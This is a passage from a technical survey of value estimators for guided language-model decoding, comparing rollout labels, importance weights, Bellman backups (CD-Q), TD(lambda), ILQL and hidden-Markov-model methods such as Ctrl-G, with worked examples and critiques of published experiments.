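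½ ‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ c [ L(θ) − L(θ*) ]

So the gradient must be large wherever the loss is far above its minimum, and training can't get stuck at a poor solution. Squared error satisfies this for a linear model on fixed features. Deep networks aren't guaranteed to satisfy it in general, because their loss can be nearly flat at bad parameters too. Engineers can bound gradients by clipping them, but they can't enforce this inequality. In the main text, Mudgal and colleagues give a weaker, informal version of the theorem, in which training reaches only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero.

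Even if all four assumptions hold, θ* is only the best parameter setting for the chosen network. A network too small to represent V will still give wrong values, and one trained on too few prompts may too. The lemma is more useful in practice because it shows that the training target is right.

### NADO and the formality test

Meng and colleagues built their 2022 method, NADO (NeurAlly-Decomposed Oracle), on rollout labelling. Its central quantity, R(s), is the value of the prefix *s* for a yes/no oracle, and it steers decoding through Bayes' rule. A small network learns R from base-model samples, using cross-entropy on their pass/fail labels. Meng and colleagues add a second term to the loss. The true R satisfies

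R(s) = Σ p(z|s) R(s+z)

because the chance of passing now is the average of the chances after each possible next token. A trained network doesn't automatically obey this rule, so the loss penalises the KL divergence between the two sides, treating each as the probability of a yes/no event. The penalty also gives the network some information about tokens that no sample contained, since the sum covers the whole vocabulary. On a task with required keywords, leaving out the penalty did little harm to keyword control, but the quality of the text held up less well over long training.

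Meng and colleagues then repeated Yang and Klein's formal translation task with the same Marian model. They chose 10,000 Spanish sentences at random, about seven percent of the training set, and sampled eight translations of each from the model. This gave 80,000 training texts, compared with about 105,000 for FUDGE. They labelled the translations with the same formality classifier that FUDGE uses, but applied it only to complete translations.

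| Method | Who wrote the training text | BLEU | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided Marian | – | 16.98 | 0.45 |
| FUDGE | People | 17.96 | 0.51 |
| NADO | Marian | 20.84 | 0.54 |
| NADO, temperature 5/4 | Marian | 21.04 | 0.53 |
| NADO, temperature 5/3 | Marian | 20.77 | 0.52 |

Meng and colleagues suggest that NADO does better because its estimator and base model describe the same distribution. That may be true, but the experiment also changed several other things. NADO shares Marian's encoder, so its estimator uses the Spanish sentence, while FUDGE's classifier uses only the English. This could explain much of the result, because most of the improvement over FUDGE is in BLEU, and access to the Spanish should help the output match a reference translation. On formality, NADO improved on FUDGE by only 0.03.

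NADO also has the consistency penalty and a different network, a three-layer decoder on top of Marian's encoder. Meng and colleagues give no error bars, which they say would have taken too much computation. Without them, a difference of 0.03 may not mean much. They also point out that the oracle may reward superficial features. Guidance removed words like "uh" and "gonna", and in one example the only change was a capital letter at the start of "where there's trouble".

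Neither Yang and Klein nor Meng and colleagues trained FUDGE's own classifier on Marian's translations. Doing so would have isolated the effect of the source of the training text. The formality test is therefore good evidence that rollout labelling works, but weak evidence about how much of the gain comes from using Marian's own translations.

### How noisy one label is

A single rollout gives a noisy estimate of a prefix's value. If the true value is 0.3, the label is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.46. Averaging the labels from *n* independent rollouts of the same prefix divides the standard deviation by √n.

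| Rollouts from the prefix | Standard deviation of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.11 |
| 84 | 0.05 |

Comparing two candidate tokens is even harder. If their values are 0.3 and 0.4 and each gets 16 rollouts, the standard deviation of the estimated difference is 0.17, which is larger than the true difference of 0.1.

Training can work despite this because the network pools information from many prefixes. A thousand similar prefixes, each with an independent label, are enough to estimate their average value to within about 0.015. But prefixes of the same response all share one label, so 80,000 responses of 30 tokens each yield 2.4 million training examples but only 80,000 independent labels. The formality test provided even less information, because Marian's eight translations of a sentence were usually identical. Meng and colleagues tried higher temperatures to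 make the translations more varied. The table of results shows that BLEU barely changed and formality fell slightly.

The noise also makes the training loss hard to interpret. At a prefix with a true value of 0.3, even a perfect estimator has an average squared error of 0.21 against the labels, which training cannot reduce.

Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noise hurt CD-FUDGE in an experiment that steered for longer responses. CD-FUDGE did well with tokenwise guidance, but with blockwise guidance it did clearly worse than their other estimator, CD-Q, which learns from the estimated values of a prefix's one-token extensions instead of the final score. When both estimators predicted the length of finished responses, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier. This is odd because the length of a finished response is already fixed. One possible explanation is that noisy labels at the early prefixes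 disturbed the whole network.

### More responses or more rollouts per prefix

Several rollouts from each prefix would reduce the noise, but they require generating far more tokens. Labelling a 500-token response once requires generating 500 tokens. Four fresh rollouts from every prefix, with 250 tokens left to write on average, require about 500,000. With that many tokens, the base model could write 1,000 complete responses, each with its own label. The extra responses are usually more useful, since they average out noise across similar prefixes and also give the estimator many more prefixes to learn from. Repeated rollouts make more sense at a few chosen points, such as the end of a step in a mathematical solution.

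For each mathematics problem, Wang and colleagues collected 14 partial solutions, picked four random positions in each, and generated one ending from each position. This gave 56 labels per problem, spread over early and late prefixes, and 2.8 million labelled texts across about 50,000 problems. Each text is labelled "correct", "incorrect" or "too long", and the estimator's probability for "correct" serves as the value.

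Rollouts can also replace the estimator, by sampling endings for each candidate during decoding. But this sampling has to be repeated for every request, whereas training an estimator does most of the computation once. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) considers a similar approach to analysing reasoning models and calls it prohibitively expensive, because it needs dozens to hundreds of new responses per input, each thousands of tokens long.

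*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* tries to reduce the noise by changing the loss. Instead of requiring every prefix's estimate to match the response's reward, it requires only the *average* of the estimates to match:

loss = ( average of V_θ(s_t) over the response − r(y) )²

With Qwen3-1.7B as the base model, this raised the average reward on harmful requests from 12.99 to 16.25. The unguided model averaged −6.47. On general instructions, the average rose from 3.13 to 5.53. Estimators trained with the usual loss gave almost the same value to every token after the first few, while the new loss produced more varied estimates.

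However, the new loss no longer targets the value. The last "prefix" is the complete response, so the network could give all the earlier prefixes arbitrary scores, make up the difference with the last score, and still reach a loss of zero. The improvement must come from how networks happen to generalise. The training text also came from existing datasets, not Qwen3, so even the usual loss did not target Qwen3's own values in this experiment. It still improved the results considerably, which is another sign that estimators can work without the base model's own samples.

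### When the base model almost never succeeds

A value estimator can learn from rollout labels only if some rollouts succeed. If the base model passes once in 1,000 attempts, 80,000 samples contain about 80 passes. If it never passes, the best-fitting estimate is zero everywhere, which can't guide decoding toward better continuations.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives two formulas for a constraint on the next token. If a sampled token satisfies the constraint with probability Z, finding one that does takes 1/Z draws on average, and the KL divergence from the original distribution to the constrained one is −log Z. The same formulas hold for whole responses. At a pass rate of one in 1,000, one success takes 1,000 responses on average, and perfect guidance has to move the model by a KL divergence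 of about 6.9.

Rare successes are especially troublesome under Bayes' rule because it depends on the ratios between values. With *k* successes, the relative error of an estimated pass rate is about 1/√k, which is 11 percent for 80 successes but 50 percent for four. Distinguishing between openings divides the successes among them, so each estimate soon relies on only a few. The exponential rule depends on differences, so confusing 0.001 with 0.002 hardly changes the result, but the rule also hardly favours the better option.

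One remedy is to split the oracle into easier parts, as Yang and Klein did with their three couplet classifiers. GPT-2's samples meet any one requirement far more often than all three. Meng and colleagues faced the problem on a task with required keywords, where their base model had never received the keywords as input. On news text, its sentences contained 0.9 percent of the required words. They first trained NADO only on the successful samples, then sampled from this rough version to find more successes, using weights to correct for the samples no longer coming from the base model. The share of required words in the output rose to 92.3 percent.

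Wang and colleagues instead dropped the problems where all 56 endings failed, about ten percent of the total. Some of these problems were ambiguous or impossible, but the filter also introduces a small bias. If the model has a one percent chance of solving a certain kind of problem, and the 56 endings are independent, all of them fail on 57 percent of such problems. The remaining problems of this kind have an average success rate of 2.3 percent in the data, so the estimator learns to predict more than twice the true rate. The effect is negligible for problems with a success rate of ten percent or more.

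### Exact values from an approximate model

Another method uses the base model's samples without labelling them. It fits a simpler language model to the samples, chosen so that the probability of satisfying a constraint can be computed exactly. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach as GeLaTo, with a hidden Markov model as the simpler model.

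A hidden Markov model moves through a sequence of hidden states. At each position, the current state determines the probabilities of the token and of the next state. The current state contains everything about the past that affects what comes next, so the calculation can work backwards from the last token instead of enumerating every possible ending.

Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, extended this from keywords to any constraint that a finite automaton can check. Their system is called Ctrl-G. An automaton reads a text token by token and keeps track of how far the constraint has progressed. To check for the phrase "gets cold", it needs three states: nothing yet, "gets" was the last word, and the phrase has appeared. Let A_t(h, d) be the probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint when the hidden state is *h* and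 the automaton is in state *d* after *t* tokens. Then

A_t(h, d) = Σ P(h′|h) Σ P(x|h′) A_{t+1}(h′, d′)

The first sum is over the next hidden states h′, the second is over the tokens *x*, and d′ is the automaton's state after reading *x*. At the maximum length, A is 1 if the automaton accepts the text and 0 otherwise. To get the value of a prefix, Ctrl-G averages A over the hidden states that the prefix might have led to, then applies Bayes' rule as usual.

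The result has no sampling noise, and a new constraint requires a new automaton but no retraining. However, the value is exact only for the hidden Markov model, so its accuracy for the base model depends on how closely the two models match. The hidden Markov model must therefore be trained on the base model's samples, since fitting it to them by maximum likelihood minimises the KL divergence between the two models. If it were fitted to human text, its values would apply to human writing instead of the base model's output.

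For GeLaTo, Zhang, Dang and colleagues trained a hidden Markov model with 4,096 hidden states on text from GPT-2 Large, drawing 200,000 new samples for each of 40 passes. They tested it on CommonGen, where the task is to write a sentence containing three to five given words in any form. Without keywords in the base model's input, GeLaTo reached a BLEU score of 30.3, compared with 26.2 for NADO, and every sentence contained all the words. The method guarantees this by giving a value of zero to any token that makes the constraint impossible. BLEU is therefore a better test of the values, and it rose during training along with the probability that the hidden Markov model assigned to GPT-2's samples. This suggests that a closer match to the base model gives better guidance, although the early versions were also worse models of English in general.

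Ctrl-G uses a larger hidden Markov model, with 32,768 states, and scored 31.5 BLEU on the CommonGen test set, compared with GeLaTo's 29.0. Zhang, Kung and colleagues also trained a hidden Markov model on five million samples from TULU2-7B, an instruction-following model, and used it for story writing. When a continuation had to contain given phrases and stay within a length range, TULU2 alone met both conditions 1 percent of the time, GPT-4 did so 59 percent of the time, and Ctrl-G always did. Human raters scored the quality of the continuations at 3.96 out of 5 for Ctrl-G, 3.88 for TULU2 and 4.26 for GPT-4.

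In one example, the model had to write a sentence ending in "in the park". A tool that only blocks impossible tokens, and so uses the constraint but not the probabilities, let the model write about something else and then attached the phrase at the end. Ctrl-G, which uses both, produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

An automaton can't check whether a text is polite or safe, so *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) combines a hidden Markov model with estimates of such attributes. A hidden state also summarizes the prefix only crudely, so *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) has a neural network read the prefix. It then directly tests how well the result predicts the base model's continuations, which would be a useful check for any method of this kind.

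### Matching the prompt and sampling settings

Samples from the right model can still come from the wrong policy, because changing the temperature or the prompt changes the model's output distribution. Suppose a response can succeed by a long route or a short one. The long route has ten easy steps, and at each step the model assigns probability 0.9 to the right token and 0.1 to a single wrong one. The short route has one hard step with even odds.

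| Sampling setting | Value of the long route | Value of the short route |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which raises 0.9 to 0.988 but leaves even odds unchanged. An estimator trained at temperature 1 would therefore steer a model running at temperature 0.5 towards the worse route. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough to reach a total probability of p. With p set to 0.8, it keeps only the right token at each easy step.

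Experiments don't always match these settings. In the formality test, Meng and colleagues sampled Marian's translations at random, but all the methods they compared used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. For their keyword tasks, they sampled with a top-p of 0.8, although their formulas describe the unrestricted model. The results were good anyway, so mismatches of this size aren't necessarily serious.

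The prompt matters for the same reason. A model told to write formally is more likely to produce a formal ending from almost any prefix. For Ctrl-G's story writing, Zhang, Kung and colleagues sampled all five million training texts with the same instruction that TULU2 received during guided decoding, "Continue the given text:". *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) adapted the Ctrl-G code to mathematical reasoning. Ctrl-G normally samples without a prompt so that one hidden Markov model can serve many tasks, but the resulting text looks very different from a solution to a mathematics problem. The paper therefore sampled 1,000 continuations of each of 2,000 prompts from its mathematics training set. It reports better control when the hidden Markov model is closely fitted to these prompts, even if that makes the model less general. That is reasonable when the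 prompts are known in advance, as they were here, but a public chatbot would need a much broader set.

### Experiments that change only the writer

The cleanest recent comparisons of training text come from related kinds of training, in which the data changes the language model's own weights. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) makes a different comparison for value functions, adding text written under guidance to the base model's own samples. The experiments that change the model's weights can show that it matters who wrote the text, but not how large the effect would be in guided decoding, because training a language model on another writer's text can also cause problems that a value estimator doesn't have.

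*CroCo* (2026) tunes language models on pairs of better and worse responses. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses. When it was trained on responses from another model, aya-3B, with everything else unchanged, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. *CroCo* concludes that the source of the responses matters, not their quality. But aya-3B has a third as many parameters as EuroLLM-9B, so the quality of the responses may well have changed too.

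*Data-Efficient Autoregressive-to-Diffusion Language Models via On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student model, which fills in masked tokens, to imitate a conventional language model, its teacher. The student improved consistently, at both four and eight billion parameters, when it trained on text it had written itself instead of text written by the teacher. The teacher still supplied the targets, so the text and the training signal came from different models.

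Results for code are more mixed. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) tunes a DeepSeek model on candidate programs written by either DeepSeek or a Qwen model, using the same function outlines and unit tests. Switching from DeepSeek's programs to Qwen's lowered the score of a standard tuning method from 0.127 to 0.112 on LiveCodeBench and from 0.122 to 0.115 on BigCodeBench Hard. The second drop amounts to a single problem, since BigCodeBench Hard has only 148. On the easier HumanEval problems, Qwen's programs gave slightly better results, probably because they covered a wider range of problems.

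## Correcting for text from another writer

Sampling from the base model takes a lot of compute, and sometimes most of the samples fail. Large collections of text by people and other models already exist, and an oracle can score them with little compute. An estimator can learn the base model's values from this text if its training corrects for the difference between the base model and the text's writers.

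The bias can be corrected because it comes only from the endings of the training text, which supply the estimator's targets. The prefixes at which the estimator learns have the same value under the base model whoever wrote them. One way to fix the targets is to weight each ending by how much more or less likely the base model was to write it than the actual writer was. The other is to ignore the ending and calculate the target from the base model's next-token probabilities.

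### Importance weights

Let μ again be the policy that wrote the text, p the base model and r the oracle's score. Multiplying and dividing by μ(c|s) turns the base model's value into an average over μ's continuations:

V(s) = Σ p(c|s) r(s+c) = Σ μ(c|s) × [ p(c|s) / μ(c|s) ] × r(s+c)

The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight. In training, we multiply the loss on each text by its weight, so the best prediction at *s* becomes V(s) instead of V^μ(s).

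In the earlier example, human writers end well 90 percent of the time after token A, and the base model does so 30 percent of the time. If there is only one good ending and one bad one, the good ending gets a weight of 0.3/0.9, or one third, and the bad one gets 0.7/0.1, or 7. Out of 100 human texts, the 90 good ones then count as 30 and the 10 bad ones count as 70, so the estimator learns the right value, 0.3.

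The method works only if we know both probabilities and μ has some chance of producing any text the base model might produce. If people never wrote the bad ending, there would be no samples of it to weight.

### Two uses in NADO

In NADO, Meng and colleagues use importance weights to correct for text sampled from a modified version of the base model. This works because they can calculate the text's probability under both models.

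One modification is the higher temperature from the formality test. Meng and colleagues draw a response *y* to the prompt *x* with probability proportional to p(y|x)^(1/T) and weight its loss by p(y|x)^(1−1/T). The exponents add up to 1, so each response counts in proportion to p(y|x), as it would without the higher temperature. At T = 5/3, a response that is 100 times as likely as another under the base model turns up only about 16 times as often, but its weight is about 6.3 times as large.

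This weight is exact if the temperature applies to whole responses. Software normally applies it token by token and rescales the probabilities to sum to one at each step. The exact weight then has an extra factor for each step, Σ p(z|s)^(1/T). At T = 5/3, this factor is 1.19 where the base model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and 1.32 where the two tokens are equally likely. Leaving it out gives too little weight to responses with more uncertain steps. Over ten steps, a response with only even choices is underweighted by a factor of 2.8 relative to one with only 0.9/0.1 choices. Marian's translations are short and mostly predictable, so the error was probably small in Meng and colleagues' experiment.

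The other modification is guidance itself. When the base model almost never passes the oracle, Meng and colleagues sample from the base model guided by a partly trained estimator R̂, and weight each sample by its base probability divided by its guided probability. If R̂ satisfies the rule that a prefix's value is the average of its extensions' values, most of the factors cancel and the weight is simply

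p(y|x) / q̂(y|x) = R̂(x) / R̂(y)

where q̂ is the guided model. Suppose R̂ gives the prompt a one percent chance of success. A finished text that it scores at 0.8 gets a weight of 0.0125, and one that it scores at 0.005 gets a weight of 2, however long the texts are. The guide must still let some failures through, though. A perfect guide would produce only successes, and an estimator trained on them would predict 1 everywhere.

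Whether this correction helps depends on how often the base model succeeds on its own. In the earlier keyword task on news text, the base model never received the keywords. Training only on successful samples (the "warm-up") put 66.7 percent of the keywords into the output, compared with 92.3 percent for the full procedure. A base model that did receive the keywords already included 74 percent of them. Training on its ordinary samples raised that to 91.9 percent, but adding the warm-up and weights gave only 86.1 percent. The warm-up also changes the estimator's starting point, so the weights may not be the cause of the difference.

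### Long texts and human writers

The weight of a continuation is the product of one ratio for each token, so it can grow or shrink exponentially with length. If every token is 1.2 times as likely under the base model as under the writer, the weight after 100 tokens is 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million, and that one text could outweigh the rest of the training set.

Few texts have a ratio above 1 at every token, but a mix of ratios above and below 1 also increases the number of texts needed. Suppose the writer always chooses between two tokens with equal probability, while the base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios are then 1.2 and 0.8. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per token. By a standard rule of thumb, the average squared weight is the number of weighted texts needed to match the information in one text from the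 base model. That number is about 50 for texts of 100 tokens and over 300 million for texts of 500.

Only the tokens after a prefix need weights, so the problem is mildest near the end of a text. Capping the weights keeps them from growing too large, but it brings back some of the bias they were meant to remove.

For human text, the weights can't be calculated, because nobody knows how likely a person was to write a given sentence. We could train a language model to imitate the human writers and use its probabilities instead, but its errors would multiply across tokens too. If its probabilities are five percent too low at every token, the weight is about 169 times too high after 100 tokens.

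### One update with CD-Q

Mudgal and colleagues avoid this multiplication by looking only one token ahead. Their estimator CD-Q trains directly on the rule that NADO adds as a penalty, that a prefix's value is the average of its extensions' values under the base model. The rule's name in reinforcement learning is the Bellman identity. CD-Q's loss is

loss = ½ Σ ( V_θ(s_t) − v_t )²

where v_t = Σ p(z|s_t) V_θ(s_t+z) for an unfinished text, and v_t = r(y) for a finished one.

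This kind of target is called a Bellman backup because it carries information backwards, from later prefixes to earlier ones. Training treats v_t as a fixed number, although the same network produces it. Otherwise, training could also reduce the loss by moving the later estimates towards the earlier one, which is the wrong direction.

Suppose the training text is "Do you require assistance?", written by a person and labelled formal. The estimator currently gives the prefix "Do you" a value of 0.55. The base model's probabilities are the same as in the earlier example, and the estimates for the three extensions are still somewhat wrong.

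| Next token | Base probability | Current estimate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| want | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| need | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| require | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

The products sum to 0.41, which is the target. An update halfway to the target moves the estimate from 0.55 to 0.48. The FUDGE recipe would instead copy the label 1 to this prefix, and moving halfway to that label would raise the estimate to 0.78. The person's choice of "require" doesn't affect CD-Q's target, which gives that word a weight of only 0.1. As the estimates for the extensions approach their true values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the target approaches 0.36, the base model's value for "Do you".

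This works for whole texts by induction from the end. The oracle gives the right values for finished texts. If the values are right for all one-token extensions of a prefix, the backup gives the right value for the prefix too. So a person can write the text, as long as the backup uses the base model's probabilities.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) puts FUDGE and one-step backups in a common framework, where both enforce the same sort of equation, but FUDGE does so over all the remaining tokens at once. The number of steps makes no difference if the base model wrote the text. If someone else wrote it, FUDGE's target depends on all of that writer's later choices, while CD-Q's one-step target depends on none of them.

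### What backups cost

CD-Q needs the base model's probability for every possible next token at every position. Computing these takes little compute with an open model, because a single pass over an existing text gives all of them, whereas generating a text takes one pass per token. But a company that sells access to its model may reveal only a few of the highest probabilities, or none.

The estimator also has to value continuations that don't appear in the training text. In the example, the base model gives "want" a probability of 0.6. If no text in the dataset begins "Do you want", nothing corrects the estimator's guess for that prefix. A guess of 0.6 instead of 0.2 raises the target for "Do you" from 0.36 to 0.60, even if the other two values are right. CD-Q replaces the writer's probabilities but doesn't supply the missing text, so the induction holds only if the data covers the prefixes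 that the base model could reach.

Errors also spread from one estimate to the next. The error in a target is the average of the errors in the extensions' estimates, and the network adds its own fitting error. Random errors partly cancel in this average, but errors in the same direction add up. If each backup adds 0.005, the estimate is 0.5 too high 100 tokens before the end. A rollout label avoids this problem because it comes directly from the oracle.

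The oracle's score also takes time to reach the start of a text. If a table held a separate entry for every prefix, and each round of training updated all the entries at once, the score would move back one token per round. Networks spread it faster because similar prefixes share parameters. In the first version of their paper, Mudgal and colleagues suggest starting with FUDGE's targets to speed up training, then switching to backups.

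Errors in the estimates distort decoding less when the estimates satisfy the Bellman identity. Meng and colleagues prove this for Bayes' rule. If every estimate is within a factor δ of the true value and responses are L tokens long, the KL divergence between the ideal guided model and the actual one is less than (2L + 2) ln δ. If the estimates also satisfy the identity exactly, the limit drops to 2 ln δ, regardless of length. For errors of up to ten percent over 50 tokens, the limits are 9.7 and 0.19. Satisfying the identity isn't enough to make estimates accurate, though. An estimator that gives 0.5 to every unfinished text satisfies it nearly everywhere, and only the oracle's scores for finished texts rule that estimator out.

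### CD-Q against CD-FUDGE

The first version of Mudgal and colleagues' paper, from October 2023, presented the use of other writers' text as a main advantage. Its abstract called controlled decoding a "novel off-policy reinforcement learning method". The 2024 version still includes the backup, under the name CD-Q, but emphasizes off-policy training less. It adds that CD-FUDGE, the version with rollout labels, works best when the training text comes from the base model.

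The clearest evidence for backups comes from the result on response length. Blockwise guidance with CD-Q needed only six candidates to match best-of-K with 50, while CD-FUDGE, whose length predictions were noisier, did clearly worse. CD-Q's advantage was especially large in predicting which of two responses was longer. This accuracy matters most for blockwise guidance, because a decoder that keeps the highest-scoring of several blocks tends to pick blocks whose scores are too high by chance.

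The advantage disappeared when the reward depended on human preferences. On 1,500 pairs of responses from a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, CD-Q agreed with the human choice 63.1 percent of the time and CD-FUDGE 62.9 percent, a difference well within the standard error of about 1.2 points. The first version had reported a similar test on 500 pairs for safety, in which the backup reached 58.8 percent, FUDGE 62.6 percent, and the reward model that supplied the training scores 69.6 percent. The difference between the backup and FUDGE is again within the margin of error.

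None of these comparisons shows how well CD-Q corrects for text from another writer. In the 2024 version, CD-FUDGE learned from the base model's rollouts, but Mudgal and colleagues don't state who wrote CD-Q's training text. The first version describes the two estimators as trained the same way except for the target, so its comparison is a fairer test of the target. But a test of the correction would also need to vary the writer, for example by training each estimator once on human text and once on the base model's samples.

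### Targets between one step and the whole text

Rollout labels are noisy, and backups copy errors. Temporal-difference learning, or TD(λ), mixes the two kinds of target. For a text of T tokens, the target for the prefix s_t is

(1 − λ) [ V_θ(s_{t+1}) + λ V_θ(s_{t+2}) + λ² V_θ(s_{t+3}) + … ] + λ^(T−t−1) r(y)

The sum in brackets covers the later unfinished prefixes of the same text. At λ = 1, the target is the oracle's score alone, which is rollout labelling. At λ = 0, the target is the estimate one token later. At λ = 0.95, the oracle's score has a weight of 38 percent in the target for a prefix 20 tokens before the end, but less than one percent for a prefix 100 tokens before it.

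In the "Do you" example, a rollout label of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.48. Using the true value one token later as the target reduces this to 0.22, because the target then varies only with the choice of the next token. CD-Q also averages over that choice, so its target has no sampling noise.

Unlike CD-Q, TD(λ) doesn't correct for text from another writer. Its targets use the prefixes that follow in the text, so they depend on the writer's choice of tokens. Given enough data from μ, it converges to V^μ for any λ. At λ = 0, an importance weight can correct for this, using only the ratio for the next token instead of a product over the whole ending. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction between methods that need only samples, such as TD and training on full outcomes, and exact backups, which need a known model. For text, the known model is the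 base model's probabilities.

Even single-token importance weights can become a problem, as *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) found when training small language models on mathematics. Its method estimates soft values under a reference model. When the reference was the original model, the weights grew as the trained model drifted away from it. Using the model that had just written the samples as the reference instead made the weights unnecessary, and average accuracy rose from 15.2 to 16.7 percent for one model and from 3.8 to 4.8 percent for another. The change also meant that the method was estimating soft values under a different model.

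Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) used TD(λ) for guided decoding in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*. They sampled all the training text from the base model and set λ to 0.95 in most experiments. Their comparison of training targets is cleaner than the one between CD-Q and CD-FUDGE. For dialogue, they trained a second estimator, "Online FUDGE", in the same way and with the same base model, LLaMA-2 7B, but with λ = 1. Value Augmented Sampling achieved higher reward at a given KL divergence from the base model. This is good evidence that partial backups can beat rollout labels even when there is no text from another writer to correct for, though it comes from one dataset and one value of λ.

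Han and colleagues also compared their method with a FUDGE classifier trained on an existing dataset of labelled summaries. GPT-4 preferred their method's summaries about 60 percent of the time. The training text, the labels and the training target all differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of who wrote the text.

Han and colleagues checked the value estimates by having the base model finish each half-written response ten times and averaging the rewards. This tests an estimator against the base model's values, even if the estimator was trained on text from elsewhere. As the training set grew from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, the squared error fell from 0.85 to 0.68, and the average reward of the guided text rose from 0.29 to 0.41.

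Another experiment by Han and colleagues shows a risk of exact backups. They trained an estimator that outputs values for all 32,000 possible next tokens in a single pass. They calculated its targets either from the exact average over the base model's probabilities, as in CD-Q, or from the tokens that appeared in the samples. The exact average did much worse, even though it removes noise. They suspect that the estimator's values for rare tokens were bad, because such tokens hardly ever appear in training. A token with a probability of one percent can shift the average by 0.5 if its value is wrong by 50, which is possible when rewards have no fixed range.

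This happened even though the base model wrote the data, so the missing tokens were mostly ones it was unlikely to use. Text from another writer would be missing some tokens that the base model often uses. Han and colleagues got better results with an estimator that reads each extended prefix separately. To reduce computation, they score only the base model's most likely tokens and give every other token the average of those scores.

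Their approach also works with a model that can be accessed only through a limited interface. To help GPT-3.5 use a home-search tool, Han and colleagues trained a small estimator using only 8,000 queries and GPT-3.5's own responses to them. Decoding required only the five most likely tokens at each step, which OpenAI's interface provided. When the prompt included one worked example, the estimator raised the success rate from 62.8 to 84.5 percent. CD-Q couldn't have calculated its exact targets from five probabilities per step.

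### Aiming at a better policy

In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) also train on existing text with Bellman backups. Their method, ILQL, estimates how well a text would turn out if the writer made better choices from then on, rather than trying to recover the base model's value.

It learns two quantities. Q(s, z) is the value of choosing token *z* after the prefix *s*, and its target is the value of the extended prefix, plus any reward received at that point. V(s) is fitted to the values of Q for the tokens that appear after *s* in the data, but with an uneven penalty:

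loss = |τ − 1(Q < V)| × ( Q(s, z) − V(s) )²

Here 1(Q < V) is 1 if V is above Q and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, the loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, and V becomes the average. At τ = 0.9, it penalizes an underestimate nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size. If half the tokens in the data lead to a value of 0.2 and half to 0.8, the average is 0.5, but τ = 0.9 gives 0.74. Repeating this at every token moves the estimate towards the value of always choosing the best continuation found in the data.

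The training target determines whose value an estimator learns from another writer's text.

| Method | Target for an unfinished text | Value learned |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | The finished text's score | The writer's |
| TD(λ) | Later estimates and the score | The writer's |
| Importance weights | The score, reweighted | The base model's |
| CD-Q | Average over the base model's next tokens | The base model's |
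| ILQL | Near the best of the writer's next tokens | A better policy's |

Snell and colleagues illustrate the difference with film reviews. Suppose most positive reviews begin "The movie was" and most negative ones "The movie wasn't", but the very best reviews also begin "The movie wasn't". An estimator of average outcomes would steer the model away from "wasn't", while ILQL can find the rare excellent ending. This helps only if the guided model can then write that ending. If it usually fails to, ILQL's estimate is too high.

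Snell and colleagues reduce this risk by fine-tuning the steered model, GPT-2 small, on the same data as the estimator, so that the base model writes more like the data. Fine-tuning also means that ILQL can train the estimator without the base model's probabilities. To deal with tokens that the data never shows, they add a loss term that lowers the values of tokens other than the one in the text.

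The ILQL paper compares ILQL with a "single-step" estimator, which learns the average outcomes in the data as FUDGE does. In one task, a model asks questions to identify an image and loses points for each turn before it succeeds. The human questioners were already close to optimal for this reward, and the single-step estimator did about as well as ILQL. When the reward also penalised questions that led to yes/no answers, which people often ask, ILQL scored −5.57 and the single-step estimator −5.91, with standard errors of about 0.13. Under a stricter version of the penalty, the scores were −6.57 and −7.63.

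The gap between the two methods was largest on Reddit comments. With real votes as the reward, ILQL scored 9.83 out of 10 and the single-step estimator 6.23. When a model's predicted votes replaced the real ones, both scored 10. Real votes are much noisier than predicted ones, so this fits the idea that backups help most when labels are noisy. But the two methods also estimate different values, so the backup may not account for the whole gap.

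Han and colleagues later ran ILQL on the base model's own samples. It worked, but less well than Value Augmented Sampling, which suggests that targeting a better policy's value isn't always an advantage when base-model samples are available. This isn't conclusive either, because the two estimators also differed in design. *Q♯* (2025) notes that controlled decoding and Value Augmented Sampling both guide with the base model's expected reward. It argues instead for learning the soft value, which takes the continuing guidance into account.

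### Later tests and current practice

More recent comparisons of backups (TD targets) and full outcomes come mostly from outside guided decoding. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes training estimators of a robot's chance of completing a task. It notes that when the data come from the policy being evaluated, both kinds of target have the same average but different noise. In its test, estimators trained on TD targets tracked the robot's progress much more consistently than those trained on full outcomes. This result measures the estimates, and steadier estimates don't necessarily lead to better choices.

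*ReST-RL* (2025) makes a similar argument for scoring partial solutions to reasoning problems. It proves that sampling one step and applying a value model tends to give a less noisy estimate than sampling a complete solution and applying a reward model. However, the proof assumes that the value model's errors average out to zero, and the main risk with backups is that they don't.

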